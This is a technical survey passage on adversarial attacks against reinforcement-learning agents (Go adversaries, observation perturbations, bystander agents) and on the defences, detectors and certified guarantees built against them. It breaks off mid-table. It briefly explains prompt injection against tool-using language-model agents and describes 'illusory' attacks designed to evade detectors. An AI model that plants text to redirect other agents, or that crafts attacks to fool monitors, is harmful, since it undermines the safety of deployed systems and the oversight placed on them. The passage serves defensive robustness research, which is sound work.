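In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even when KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing power as before. Its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, but only to 17.5% at 100,000.

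In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo against an adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. KataGo used a convolutional network, which works outward from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring of stones.

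| Defended program | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
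| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences can't be ranked against each other because the amount of search differs too much between rows. The 65% in the second row falls to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI. The 81% in the fifth row falls to 4% at 4,096 visits. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the victim searched more.

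Five of the six adversaries use some form of the ring attack. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer cautioned against reading much into the particular variants. The sixth adversary uses the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones and then can't capture back because of a rule against repeating positions.

In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. But a new adversary could still win with a variant of the attack that a human would find no harder to counter than the earlier ones.

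Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result for transformers. Against their network, which mixes transformer and convolutional layers, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70% to 24% over 720 games. But they didn't retrain the adversary against the new network. The games also started from positions that already contained a ring, and both networks were small and had learned from human games. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% at far more visits after they trained the adversary against it. A low success rate for an adversary trained against a different network is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

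Transformers are becoming standard in Go. KataGo's release of 29 July 2026 was its first official version to support them, and the project plans to use them for self-play too. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that this change alone will not remove the weakness. The researchers suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

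### Opponents that read the victim's network

The adversaries so far learned about their victims from moves or queries. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave the opponent a view inside the victim's network at every step. They used Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each policy controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained four kinds of opponent against each victim for another 50 million:

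- The black-box control saw only the pitch.
- The "action and value" opponent also saw the victim's probability for each action and its estimate of $V$.
- The "latent" opponent saw the activations in the last layer of the victim's network.
- The "full" opponent saw all of these.

A white-box opponent can use the victim's action probabilities to see what it is likely to do next, while a black-box opponent has to wait until the victim acts. The attack is still causal, because the probabilities are computed from the present state. The victim's value estimate helps the opponent learn its own value function, which should be roughly the negative of the victim's. The activations show how the victim represents the position.

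All three white-box opponents outscored the black-box control. The latent and full opponents did best, and after 5 million steps they matched the control's performance after 50 million. The opponents trained with PPO and did not compute gradients through the victim, so the gain came entirely from the extra observations. The opponents could also see the pitch, so the victim's activations gave them no new facts about the game, but they saved the opponents from having to learn how the victim would respond.

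Casper and colleagues count any opponent that makes the victim fail as adversarial, so some of these opponents may just have become better at football. The Go experiments ruled this out by testing the adversary against amateurs. A similar test here would show how much of the white-box advantage came from exploiting weaknesses specific to the victim.

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box opponents are more useful to defenders than to attackers, because an outside attacker may have neither the policy's weights nor unlimited training games against it, particularly if the developer offers the policy only as an online service.

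### Bystanders

An attacker may not be able to enter the victim's game as an opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains "neutral" agents to attack the victim. These agents share the victim's environment but take no part in its task, such as other cars on the road or units in the strategy game StarCraft II that belong to neither army.

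The attacker doesn't know the victims' rewards or see the whole environment, but learns at the end of each episode how the victims fared. Peng and colleagues reward the neutral agents for damaging the victims and delaying their task. Because the attacker can't measure this at each step, a recurrent network estimates it from what the neutral agents observe. It learns by minimising

$$\Big(R-\sum_t \hat r_t\Big)^2,$$

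where $R$ is a reward based on the final outcome and $\hat r_t$ is the estimate for step $t$. Many sets of estimates would add up to $R$ in a single episode. Over many episodes, the network can learn which observations tend to come before a failure and assign more of the reward to those steps.

| Task | Victims' win rate without attack | Victims' win rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one marine against one | 100% | 4% |
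| StarCraft II, one colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, mixed armies | 96% | 0% |
| Driving on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

Peng and colleagues say that the attack cut win rates to 10% or less in every task, but their own figures for the two driving tasks are above 10%. The intersection was also the only task the victims often failed without an attack.

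Peng and colleagues' comparison of reward methods is evidence that the damage depended heavily on what the neutral agents had learned, and not just on the presence of extra cars or soldiers. With eight marines on each side, neutral agents trained with a conventional reward lowered the victims' win rate by about 20 points, compared with about 80 for agents trained with the estimated reward. But a neutral car can also cause a failure by blocking the road or causing a crash, which would defeat a good driver too. Masking the victims' observations of the neutral agents, as in *Adversarial Policies*, would help show how much of the damage came from misleading the victims.

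### Planted text

Language-model agents, which developers increasingly train by reinforcement learning to use web browsers, email and other tools, face a similar problem. Much of what such an agent observes is text written by strangers, so an attacker can alter its observations without access to its software by planting text where the agent will read it. This is called prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests defences against prompt injection with an attacker that adapts to each defence. As in Go, a detector trained on known attacks remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts again. The defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict which sources can supply the details of an action, such as the address to which the agent sends an email, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. The benchmark reports single estimates without repeated runs, so small differences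 between defences mean little.

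## Defences by training and by detection

KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by training the program on positions in which the attack was already under way. Researchers have tried similar training for policies that receive false observations. Others leave the policy as it is and add a detector to look for signs of an attack. Either kind of defence has to withstand an attacker who knows about it and adapts, but most tests of detectors have not included such an attacker.

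### Training on gradient attacks

In adversarial training, the developer perturbs the policy's observations during training so that it learns to act well on perturbed inputs. Early versions for DQNs assumed an attacker who uses gradients, and added perturbed frames to the replay buffer, the store of experience from which a DQN learns. Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that this approach was not very successful in Atari games.

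Pattanaik and colleagues later trained simulated robots against perturbations computed from the critic's gradient. This attack is weak, sometimes weaker than random noise, so a policy can learn to resist it without becoming much more robust to other attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested policies trained this way against six attacks, including their own learned attack, SA-RL. On Hopper, the lowest return across the attacks was 291, compared with 636 for a policy with no adversarial training.

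Retraining may not protect against universal perturbations either. Tekgul and Marchal cite research on image classifiers in which an attacker could easily compute a new universal perturbation for the retrained network.

### Penalising sensitivity

Smoothness regularisation, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, penalises the policy during training for reacting to small changes in its input. In outline, the developer chooses the weights $\theta$ to solve

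$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner maximum is the largest change in behaviour that any permitted false observation $\hat s$ can cause. A gradient search may miss this maximum and so underestimate it. The alternative, a convex relaxation, gives an upper bound on the change over all of $B(s)$, though this bound may be higher than the true maximum.

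The defence is designed for attackers who stay within the limit used in training, however they choose the perturbation. Its weakness is that a false reading often looks exactly like a real change, so a policy that ignores an error of 0.05 in a joint angle will also ignore a real movement of 0.05. On Hopper, the largest $\kappa$ that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced the policy's return without an attack to 1,436, less than half that of an ordinary policy.

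The penalty also can't help in the gridworld where the attacker reports a neighbouring cell, because the right actions in cells A and B differ and the penalty could only push the policy towards taking the same action in both.

### Why a deceived policy needs memory

If the attacker's rule is fixed, the victim faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Each observation gives only partial information about the true state, so the best policy generally depends on past observations and actions as well as the latest observation.

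Suppose a robot moves one cell to the right at every step, and an attacker can shift each position report by up to one cell. The first report is 5, so the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6, and after its next move it must be in cell 5, 6 or 7. The second report is 4, so the robot must also be in cell 3, 4 or 5. A robot that stores the first report can work out that it is in cell 5, while one without memory still has three possible positions. To prevent the robot with memory from working out its position, the attacker has to keep the false reports consistent with its movement, for example by always reporting a position one cell too far to the left.

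The policy with memory that nearly defeated the gridworld attacker came from a POMDP solver and needed only eight memory states. Such solvers cannot handle problems as large as controlling the MuJoCo robots, so the policy for those was an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to carry forward from earlier steps.

### Training against a learned attacker

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), replaces the weak gradient attacker with a network that learns alongside the policy:

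1. The attacker's network is held fixed while the policy plays a batch of steps on false observations and updates its weights with PPO.
2. The policy is held fixed while the attacker plays a batch and updates its own weights, with the victim's lost reward as its reward.
3. The two steps repeat until training ends.

During its own updates, the policy learns from the false observations alone. Giving it the true states at this stage led to worse results.

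The table shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest average return under any of the six attacks. For each entry that used adversarial or alternating training, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. Attacking a single policy involved hundreds of separately trained attackers.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
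|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Against critic gradients | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Memory only | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Alternating | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
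| Alternating, with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| All three | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory alone did little, because training without a deceptive attacker does not reward a policy for cross-checking its observations. Alternating training without the smoothness penalty did badly on Ant, whose many sensor readings give an attacker more ways to exploit the network itself. Combining memory, alternating training and the smoothness penalty worked best on every robot, though on Walker2d the penalty added almost nothing.

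The combination still lost 46% of its return on Hopper. The six attacks also did not include PA-AD, which is usually stronger than SA-RL.

Alternating training helps less against larger perturbations. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, found that it improved victims' performance under attack by an average of 10% at a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 8% at 0.2. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the observations, improved performance by 61% and 15% at the same budgets. *Illusory Attacks* measures budgets by overall (Euclidean) size, so they aren't directly comparable to the limits Zhang and colleagues used.

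### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker. The tests included SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, worst attack | Robust, no attack | Robust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
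| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

On Ant, the worst attack reduced the robust policy's return by only 4%, but robust training had already reduced it by 68%. Robust training gives a higher average return only if the attacker reaches more than about 44% of episodes for Ant and 74% for HalfCheetah. An operator might still prefer it below those rates, since average return is a poor measure of the harm a single fall does.

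Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. They consider only false observations for which the best action is the same as in the true state. The ordinary optimal policy is then optimally robust, because it takes the right action whichever of these observations it receives. The argument doesn't cover the gridworld attack, where the best action for the false observation differs from the best action for the true state. Li and colleagues think that most practical tasks meet the condition, which seems reasonable for tiny perturbations but less so for large ones.

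Li and colleagues blame the loss on how training proceeds. For example, a standing robot's clumsy first attempt at running might earn slightly more than standing still when there is no attack, but under the strongest attack the robot falls and earns less. Training against that attacker therefore discourages the attempt, even if a skilled and robust way of running would earn far more. Policy-gradient training moves in small steps, so it can get stuck at such a point. Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training so that the policy can get past these points. They report that it consistently did better than training against the strongest attacker.

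The results for all three defences combined also suggest that the performance lost to a defence depends on the method. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained with all three returned 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the worst attack tested. This is far above the robust policy of Li and colleagues, but the combined defence was not tested against PA-AD.

### Computing an optimal defence

McMahan and colleagues object to defences built for one known attack, because the attacker can respond with a new one. An attacker could even lie about the method it uses, to lure the victim into a policy that suits the attacker. They define the optimal defence as the policy that does best against the attacker's best response to it:

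$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in BR(\pi)} V^{\pi,\nu}.$$

Here $\nu$ is an attack, $BR(\pi)$ is the set of attacks that serve the attacker best against $\pi$, and $V^{\pi,\nu}$ is the victim's expected return.

If the attacker can alter observations, computing the optimal defence policy is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Computing an approximately optimal policy is also NP-hard, even if neither side uses memory. McMahan and colleagues' proof uses the fact that defending against even a single, fully known attack requires solving a POMDP.

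This puzzle shows why the problem is hard. The environment has a list of rules such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is true, or $z$ is false". It picks a rule at random, and the victim assigns a value to each variable in turn, receiving a reward of 1 if the values satisfy the rule. This is easy when the victim can see the rule, but the attacker hides it and shows only the variable's name. A victim without memory must then give each variable the same value whichever rule was picked, so it is guaranteed the reward only if its values satisfy every rule on the list. Finding such values is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

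In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy can choose the best action for each state separately. False observations can make several true states look the same to the victim, so its policy must respond to all of them in the same way.

The problem becomes tractable if the victim sees the true state and the attacker can interfere only elsewhere, for example by changing actions. For a purely hostile attacker and an episode of fixed length, the victim can work backwards from the last step:

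$$V_h(s)=\max_a\ \min_{a^\dagger\in B(s,a)}\Big(r_h(s,a^\dagger)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big]\Big),$$

where $a^\dagger$ is the action the attacker substitutes for $a$ at step $h$. The attacker moves after seeing the victim's choice, so the victim gains nothing by randomising and can simply check every action. This takes polynomial time.

McMahan and colleagues tried the method on their 10-by-10 grid, where the attacker could act only in two areas. The defended policy took a path between them and kept its full return of 3 under the strongest attack. This worked because a safe route existed and the defender knew where attacks were possible. Hardness applies to the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good defences for particular tasks.

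### Predicting the next frame

Visual Foresight, a defence that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to detect false observations and recover from them. A second network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The defence compares the policy's action ratings for the predicted and received frames. If the ratings differ by more than a threshold, the defence treats the received frame as false and the policy acts on the predicted one.

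This defence assumes that earlier frames are a sound basis for prediction. Tekgul and Marchal tested it in Pong, where it predicted every fourth observation from the previous three. They also tested a DQN trained with the smoothness penalty. Both defended policies scored 21 without an attack. The table gives average scores over ten episodes. UAP-S and UAP-O are the universal perturbations found by iterative search.

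| Defence | $\epsilon$ | FGSM | Averaged gradient, during the episode | Averaged gradient, beforehand | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | −21.0 | −20.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.02 | 21.0 | −19.7 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.02 | −14.6 | −20.5 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |

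Visual Foresight kept the full score against FGSM but fell to −21, the lowest possible score, against a precomputed averaged gradient. Tekgul and Marchal call it effective against UAP-S, which overstates the result, since the policy's average score fell from 21 to 0.7.

A universal perturbation is the same for every input, so the predictor may reproduce it in the predicted frame as part of the background. The policy would then choose the same wrong action for the predicted and observed frames. This can't be the whole explanation, because UAP-O is identical in every frame and did less damage than the averaged gradient. Tekgul and Marchal point to the accuracy of the predictor and the choice of threshold.

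The policy trained with the smoothness penalty withstood every attack with perturbations of 0.01, but performed much worse under every attack at 0.02. Its training limit was 1/255, or about 0.004, so it tolerated perturbations two and a half times as large as those in training, but not five times as large. Training with a higher limit led to poor performance.

In Freeway, the same defence failed more gradually. The defended policy scored 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for an undefended policy. It still scored at least 29.4 at $\epsilon=0.02$ and about 21 at $\epsilon=0.05$. With Visual Foresight, the score fell to 1.1 at $\epsilon=0.02$ when the attack used the averaged gradient computed during the episode.

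### Watching the victim's actions

Tekgul and Marchal's defence, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³), looks for unusual sequences of actions and ignores observations. It assumes an attacker who perturbs observations throughout the episode.

In Pong, the detector first watches 12 normal episodes and records how often each action follows each other action. Another 24 normal episodes show how much these frequencies usually vary, which sets the threshold for an alarm. During deployment, the detector measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current episode's frequencies $q$ and the normal ones $p$:

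$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose that after choosing *up*, a normal policy next chooses *up*, *stay* and *down* with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An episode in which the frequencies of these actions are 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13 has a divergence of about 0.007, which is ordinary variation. If a universal perturbation pushes the policy towards *down* and the frequencies become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.8.

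AD³ detected all five attacks in every Pong game without a false alarm. In Freeway, it caught only 50% and 60% of the averaged-gradient attacks on a PPO policy. In Breakout, games under attack often ended before the detector had seen enough actions to detect the attack.

The detector also can't protect the policy from the start of an episode. In Pong it ignores the first 400 steps, nearly 27 seconds at 15 decisions a second, because the frequencies are unstable early on. Detection doesn't restore the policy's performance either. Tekgul and Marchal report that the protected victim lost no Pong games, but they assume that it suspends the game when the alarm sounds, and they count a suspended game as not lost. A car on a motorway would need a safer fallback than stopping.

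Tekgul and Marchal did not test AD³ against an attacker who knew about it. They acknowledge that such an attacker could perturb fewer observations, but argue that this would also reduce the damage. The reduction may be small, because the timed attacks described earlier did heavy damage while perturbing few steps, as few as two in Pong. Perturbing so few steps would barely change the action frequencies.

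### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues built the detector into the attacker's problem. Their illusory attack minimises the victim's return while keeping what the victim experiences statistically close to a normal episode:

$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu\big)\le\epsilon_{\text{det}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under attack $\nu$. The parameter $\epsilon_{\text{det}}$ limits how detectable the attack is, which is separate from the size of the perturbation. When $\epsilon_{\text{det}} = 0$, the attack is a perfect illusory attack.

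Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim makes one choice, and its expected return is 1 without an attack. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable over many episodes. A perfect illusory attacker always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2. The victim then sees state 1 with probability $\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac13$, the same as without an attack. Its expected return is 1/6, so remaining hidden reduces the attacker's damage by a sixth.

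In a longer task, a perfect illusory attacker can show the victim a simulated world. It picks a false starting state, such as a mirror image of the real one, and uses a model of the environment to calculate how that state would change in response to the victim's actions. In a pole-balancing task, the victim might see itself steadying a pole that leans left while the real pole leans right and falls.

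Such an attack defeats Visual Foresight and AD³ by construction, because the frames follow the normal dynamics and the actions occur with their normal frequencies. If $\alpha$ is a detector's false-alarm rate and $\beta$ is the share of attacks it misses, then

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu\big).$$

With a false-alarm rate of 3% and a divergence of 0.1 per episode, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked episodes. But evidence accumulates across episodes, so only a perfect illusory attack stays hidden indefinitely. Ten independent episodes, for example, have a combined divergence of 1, which raises the limit to about 69%.

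Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned illusory attacks on two balancing tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The victims used a detector from Haider and colleagues, which was trained on normal episodes and set to a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught nearly all of the SA-RL-style attacks but very few illusory ones. The researchers adjusted the limit on divergence to the detector's sensitivity in each task, which gave the attacker an important advantage.

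They also showed videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten people unfamiliar with such attacks. The participants usually recognised the conventional attacks as suspicious, but judged illusory attacks and normal episodes almost alike. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

An illusory attack requires an attacker who knows the environment's dynamics, sees the true state and has a large perturbation budget. The environment must also contain some randomness, because if every episode starts in the same state and follows fixed rules, the only sequence that looks normal is the true one. The victim must have no other source of information. In the two-state example, a victim that could see its rewards would soon notice a return of 1/6 instead of 1.

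A detector that uses only the victim's observations and actions will miss some attacks, however good its statistical test is. A sensor that the attacker doesn't control avoids this limit. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the observation channel.

### Benchmarks and libraries

Image-classification researchers have shared libraries of attacks and defences, such as Foolbox and CleverHans, and a common ranking in RobustBench. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) describes an open-source library intended to provide the same for reinforcement learning. A user loads a trained policy, chooses an attack, a defence and a range of perturbation sizes, and gets standard measures of performance.

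Mohan and colleagues evaluated 192 combinations of attack and defence, using DQN, PPO and SAC (another actor-critic method) policies on lunar-landing and highway-driving tasks. The seven defences all process the observation before the policy receives it, so the policy needs no retraining. They include adding noise, rounding each reading to 4 bits, taking a median or moving average of recent observations, and replacing suspicious observations with the last clean one. A moving average of three observations did consistently well, while some common defences did more harm than the attacks. Rounding, for example, can do harm because four bits allow only 16 values, so a reading between −1 and 1 changes in steps of about 0.13, which is coarse for landing a spacecraft.

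All three attacks (FGSM, PGD and a method that alters only the most influential readings) use gradients. The library computes them on the policy alone and then applies the defence, so the attacks do not account for it. This favours the moving average. A perturbation that switches sign at every step shrinks to a third of its size when averaged over three steps, but a constant perturbation passes through unchanged. An obvious next test would be a universal perturbation, followed by an attacker trained with the defence in place.

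The default PGD attack is also mild. It takes ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so without a random start, a reading reaches the limit of $\epsilon$ only if all ten steps move it in the same direction.

### Results by type of attack

In the table, "fixed" means universal perturbations, and "not tested" means that none of the experiments described here included the combination. Percentages for robots show how much of its own return the defended policy lost. An asterisk marks the worst result from a set of both gradient and learned attacks.

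| Defence | Fixed attacks | Gradient attacks | Learned adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against critic gradients | Not tested | Not reported separately | Lost over 80% on every robot* |
| Smoothness penalty | Pong: 21 at 0.01, about −21 at 0.02 | Pong, FGSM: 21 at 0.01, −14.6 at 0.02. Hopper: lost 69% | Lost 17% (HalfCheetah) to 71% (Hopper) |
| Alternating training, memory and smoothness penalty | Not tested | Not reported separately | Lost 16% (Walker2d) to 46% (Hopper)* |
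| Training against the strongest attacker (Li and colleagues) | Not tested | Lost 3% (Ant) to 52% (Hopper) | Lost 4% (Ant) to 51% (Hopper) |
| Visual Foresight | Pong: −21 to 0.7 at 0.01 | Pong, FGSM: 21 | Not tested |
| AD³ | Detected in every Pong game, but in only 60% of games for one Freeway policy | FGSM detected in every Pong game | Not tested |
| Detector trained on normal episodes (Haider and colleagues) | Not tested | Detected nearly always in CartPole | SA-RL-style attacks detected nearly always, illusory attacks rarely |
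| Moving average (Mohan and colleagues) | Not tested | Consistently strong | Not tested |

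## Certified guarantees against adaptive attackers

The results for the defences above depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A certificate is a proven lower bound on performance against every attack within a stated budget, including untried ones. For a running policy, the proof must allow for an attacker who adapts during the episode, which the standard proof from image classification does not.

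### One action or the whole return

A per-action certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the step budget changes the policy's action for a given observation. If every step of an episode has such a certificate, the attacker can't affect the episode. The first action is the same as it would be without an attack, so the same random events lead to the same next state, and this repeats at every later step.

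This chain breaks if even one step has no certificate. If step 40 has none, for example, an attack might change the action there and take the victim to a state it would not otherwise have visited. The certificates for steps 41 onwards then apply to observations the victim may never receive. To guarantee anything about the return, the defender would have to certify every state that could follow, and each further uncertified step adds more such states. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore calls the resulting guarantee on total reward vacuous or impractical to compute.

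A long episode is likely to have gaps, or steps without a certificate. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being certified, all 100 steps of an episode are certified only 37% of the time. Many gaps are harmless, such as those in Pong while the ball is far from the paddle. The problem is worse for a robot with continuous commands, because almost any perturbation changes the command slightly.

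A whole-return certificate instead guarantees that the expected total reward stays above a threshold, even if individual actions change. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, offer certificates for both individual actions and whole returns, but according to *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), their method handles only attackers who do not adapt.

### Randomised smoothing for a fixed input

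Most whole-return certificates build on randomised smoothing, a defence for classifiers. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, repeats this many times, and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. Suppose the answer "cat" has probability $p$. If an attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, the probability of "cat" is still at least

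$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the shift.

An example with a single-number input shows where the formula comes from. The true value is 0, and the classifier answers "cat" if the noisy value is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which happens with probability $p$. An attacker who raises the input by $B$ reduces this probability to exactly $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, shows that a shift of length $B$ cannot reduce the probability further for any other classifier with the same $p$. With $p=0.9$, "cat" therefore remains the majority answer under any shift shorter than $1.28\sigma$.

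The proof requires that the attack shift only the mean of the input's Gaussian distribution. This is true if the attacker chooses the shift without knowing the noise.

### How two steps break the proof

An adaptive attacker sees the victim's actions, which depend on the noise added to earlier observations, and can therefore base later perturbations on that noise. For this reason, the same formula does not directly apply to a whole episode treated as one long input with noise added to each observation.

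Suppose a drone reads one number at each of two steps. The true value is 0 both times, and the drone adds its own noise with $\sigma=1$. It turns right if the first noisy reading is positive and left otherwise. It then crashes if the second noisy reading is above 1.28 after a right turn, or below −1.28 after a left turn. Without an attack, it survives 90% of the time.

An attacker with a total budget of 1 leaves the first reading unchanged, watches which way the drone turns, and then adds 1 to the second reading after a right turn or subtracts 1 after a left turn. The two noisy readings were independent before the attack, but now have a correlation of about 0.56, because a positive first reading leads to a higher second one. Moving the centre of a Gaussian cannot create a correlation, so the attacked readings are not a shifted copy of the clean ones and the static proof no longer applies.

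Adapting also helps this attacker, reducing the drone's survival rate to 61%. An attacker who had to fix both perturbations in advance could reduce it only to about 76%, by pushing the first reading towards a right turn and then raising the second.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues proved that a guarantee against adaptive attackers is still possible. In their defence, policy smoothing, the victim adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before acting on it. It draws noise only once per decision, so the defence needs almost no extra computation.

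The attacker may choose each perturbation $\epsilon_t$ at random or by any rule, using everything that has happened so far, including the earlier noise and the current observation before noise. Only the current and future noise must remain unknown. An episode budget $B$ limits all the perturbations together:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}\le B.$$

If an outcome, such as "the total reward is at least 10", has probability at least $p$ without an attack, its probability under any such attack is at least

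$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

This bound has the same form as the one for a fixed input, although the attacker is stronger. In the drone example it gives $\Phi(1.28-1)=0.61$, which equals the survival rate under the adaptive attack. Adapting can thus help an attacker against a particular policy, but it cannot push the result below the bound that already applied to attackers who do not adapt.

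Kumar and colleagues call the central step of the proof an adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma. The argument runs as follows:

1. **Remove the attacker's randomness.** An attacker who chooses at random is mixing several possible choices. Always making the most harmful of them does at least as much damage, so the proof only has to cover deterministic attackers.
2. **Use the whole budget.** The proof lengthens the last perturbation until nothing is left over. This cannot make the worst case better for the victim.
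3. **Merge the perturbations, starting from the end.** Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the worst-case damage depends only on the length of a perturbation. The last two, with lengths $a$ and $b$, therefore have the same worst case as a single one of length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ at the earlier step. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first step.
4. **Apply the static result.** What remains is a fixed shift of one Gaussian number.

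Using the whole budget at once is not the best attack on every policy. Doing so on the first reading changes which way the drone turns but does not make it crash more often. The lemma compares the drone with the most fragile game possible, in which the first reading decides the outcome.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give a shorter proof of the same kind of bound. Applied to observations, it considers the sum

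$$M=\sum_t \frac{\epsilon_t\cdot\delta_t}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the noise at step $t$. This sum determines how much more likely a given run is with the attack than without it. The attacker has to choose $\epsilon_t$ before the victim draws $\delta_t$, so each term adds a variance of $\|\epsilon_t\|_2^2/\sigma^2$. If the attacker spends the whole budget, $M$ has a normal distribution with variance $B^2/\sigma^2$ however the attacker reacts to events.

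The bound is also tight. Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game that reaches it exactly, so nobody can improve it without making assumptions about the game or the policy.

### From 100 steps to 400

Suppose a smoothed policy succeeds in 90% of episodes without an attack, and the attacker changes every observation by a Euclidean length of $0.1\sigma$. Over $T$ steps, the changes have a combined Euclidean length of $B=0.1\sigma\sqrt{T}$.

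| Steps | $B/\sigma$ | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
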